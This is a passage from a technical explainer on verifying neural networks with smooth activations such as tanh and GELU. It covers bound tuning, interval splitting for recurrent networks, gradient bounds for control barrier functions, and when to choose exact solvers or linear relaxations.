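The new method shows no improvement for sigmoid, an improvement of one image for tanh and a modest improvement for GELU. The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times more proofs comes from an unusual activation, z · tanh(z), and from a comparison with a different tool. For tanh, the new method took 83 minutes in total and α-CROWN took 60. The new method's main advantage is that it extends easily to other activations, since adding one requires only a formula for the points of equal slope or an upper bound on how steep the function can be.

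### Splitting the interval

Tuning the slopes cannot always make the bound tight. When x ranges more widely in the two-neuron example, from −3 to 3, the output still never exceeds 0.30, but no choice of slopes gives an upper bound below about 0.55.

Splitting the range fixes this. On each part the curve bends less, so the lines fit better:

| Range of x | Best bound from parallel lines |
|---|---|
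| −3 to 0 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 0.27 |

All three bounds are below 0.35, so together they prove the property for the whole range. This method is called branch-and-bound: the verifier computes a bound, splits the range wherever the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. A ReLU neuron needs at most one split, at zero, whereas a tanh neuron stays curved however often the verifier splits it. The gap between the tanh neuron's bounding lines does shrink with the square of the interval's width.

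*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) applies splitting to recurrent networks, where a loose line at one time step loosens every later one. When the first attempt at a proof fails, their program finds the neurons whose input range includes zero. It ranks them by their estimated influence on the correct class, keeps the top five and splits the earliest first. Each split creates two subproblems, and the program has to prove both.

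For tanh, zero is not always the best place to split. If the range runs from −0.2 to 3, splitting at zero separates only a short stretch where tanh is already almost straight. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore choose the point that minimises the total area between the lines on both sides.

The tests used 50 examples per network and increased the allowed change to the input in increments of 0.001 until the proof without splitting failed, then checked whether a proof with splitting succeeded at that size. With CIFAR-10 images cut into eight steps, splitting succeeded on 35 of 50 examples for a tanh network with 16 neurons. With 32 steps it succeeded on 16, and with 32 steps and 64 neurons on only 4. On pen strokes with 35 steps, it succeeded on none for a tanh network with 128 neurons. Each success may mean very little, since it shows only that the proved limit grew by at least 0.001. Splitting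 always increased the running time, more for tanh than for ReLU, because the program has to compute new lines for every branch.

In 2025, Shi and colleagues published the most general form of branch-and-bound, which handles arbitrary nonlinear functions. Lin and Hong cite it as related work, but neither 2026 paper includes it in its main comparison, so how well it now performs remains open. Kern and Antal's team compared their lines with α-CROWN, which tunes slopes but does not split, and Lin and Hong compared splitting with no splitting. Combining tuned lines with splitting might well prove some of the GELU images that remained unproved.

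The same approach extends to conditions on derivatives. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compute lines that enclose a network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the layers' slopes, so the method has to bound products of two unknown numbers a and b. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

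ab ≥ a₀ · b + b₀ · a − a₀ · b₀

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The program combines this inequality with similar ones for the other ends of the ranges to get linear bounds on the whole certificate condition, and it splits the state space where those bounds are too loose. Vertovec and colleagues report that this method handles larger networks than SMT solvers can. It works directly on the smooth certificate, without a piecewise-linear copy.

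### Choosing between the routes

None of these studies ran both routes on the same network, so the comparison below rests on separate experiments.

| Method | Sound for the smooth network? | Complete? | Size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact solver with a margin | yes, if the bound δ is proved | only for outputs far enough from the limit | worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons |
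| equivalence checking, Eleftheriadis and colleagues | only with a further bound that links one network to the smooth one | yes, for piecewise-linear networks | over 10 minutes with two of 7,960 parameters changed |
| differential verification, Kern, Manino and colleagues | yes | no | up to about 10,000 neurons, but the bound can be too loose to use |
| tuned lines, Kern, Antal and colleagues | yes | no | six layers of 500 tanh neurons, 83 minutes for 100 images |
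| lines with limited splitting, Lin and Hong | yes | no | recurrent networks with up to 128 neurons |

Soundness here refers to the mathematics, so rounding can still invalidate a result. Kern, Manino and colleagues state that their proofs assume the eigenvalues they compute numerically are correct.

Verifying the smooth network directly comes close to completeness if the input region can be split without limit. If the network satisfies a property by any margin, enough splitting will make the linear bounds tight enough to prove it. But the number of parts can be enormous. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

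For most tanh and GELU networks, it is better to try verifying the smooth network directly first. Computing a tight δ requires tight input ranges for the neurons, and Kern and Manino's team computed theirs with α-CROWN. A developer with the tools to make δ small therefore already has a verifier that accepts the smooth network. Verifying the piecewise-linear version with a margin is still reasonable for a small network on which an exact solver is fast, or when a proof about that version already exists and holds by more than δ.

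### When the proof fails

A failed proof on either route does not show that the smooth network violates the property. In the GELU experiment on CIFAR-10, the attack program found no counterexample for 60 images, and the tuned lines proved 21 of them robust. The other 39 are undecided. Some may be robust, with lines too loose to prove it, and others may have a counterexample that the attack missed.

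When an exact solver fails to prove the property with its margin, it returns an input that the developer can run through the smooth network. A linear relaxation may not return one, but the input where its bound is worst is a good candidate to try. If the smooth network behaves correctly on that input, using more pieces or splitting further may complete the proof. If it doesn't, the input is a real counterexample, and a tighter bound won't help.
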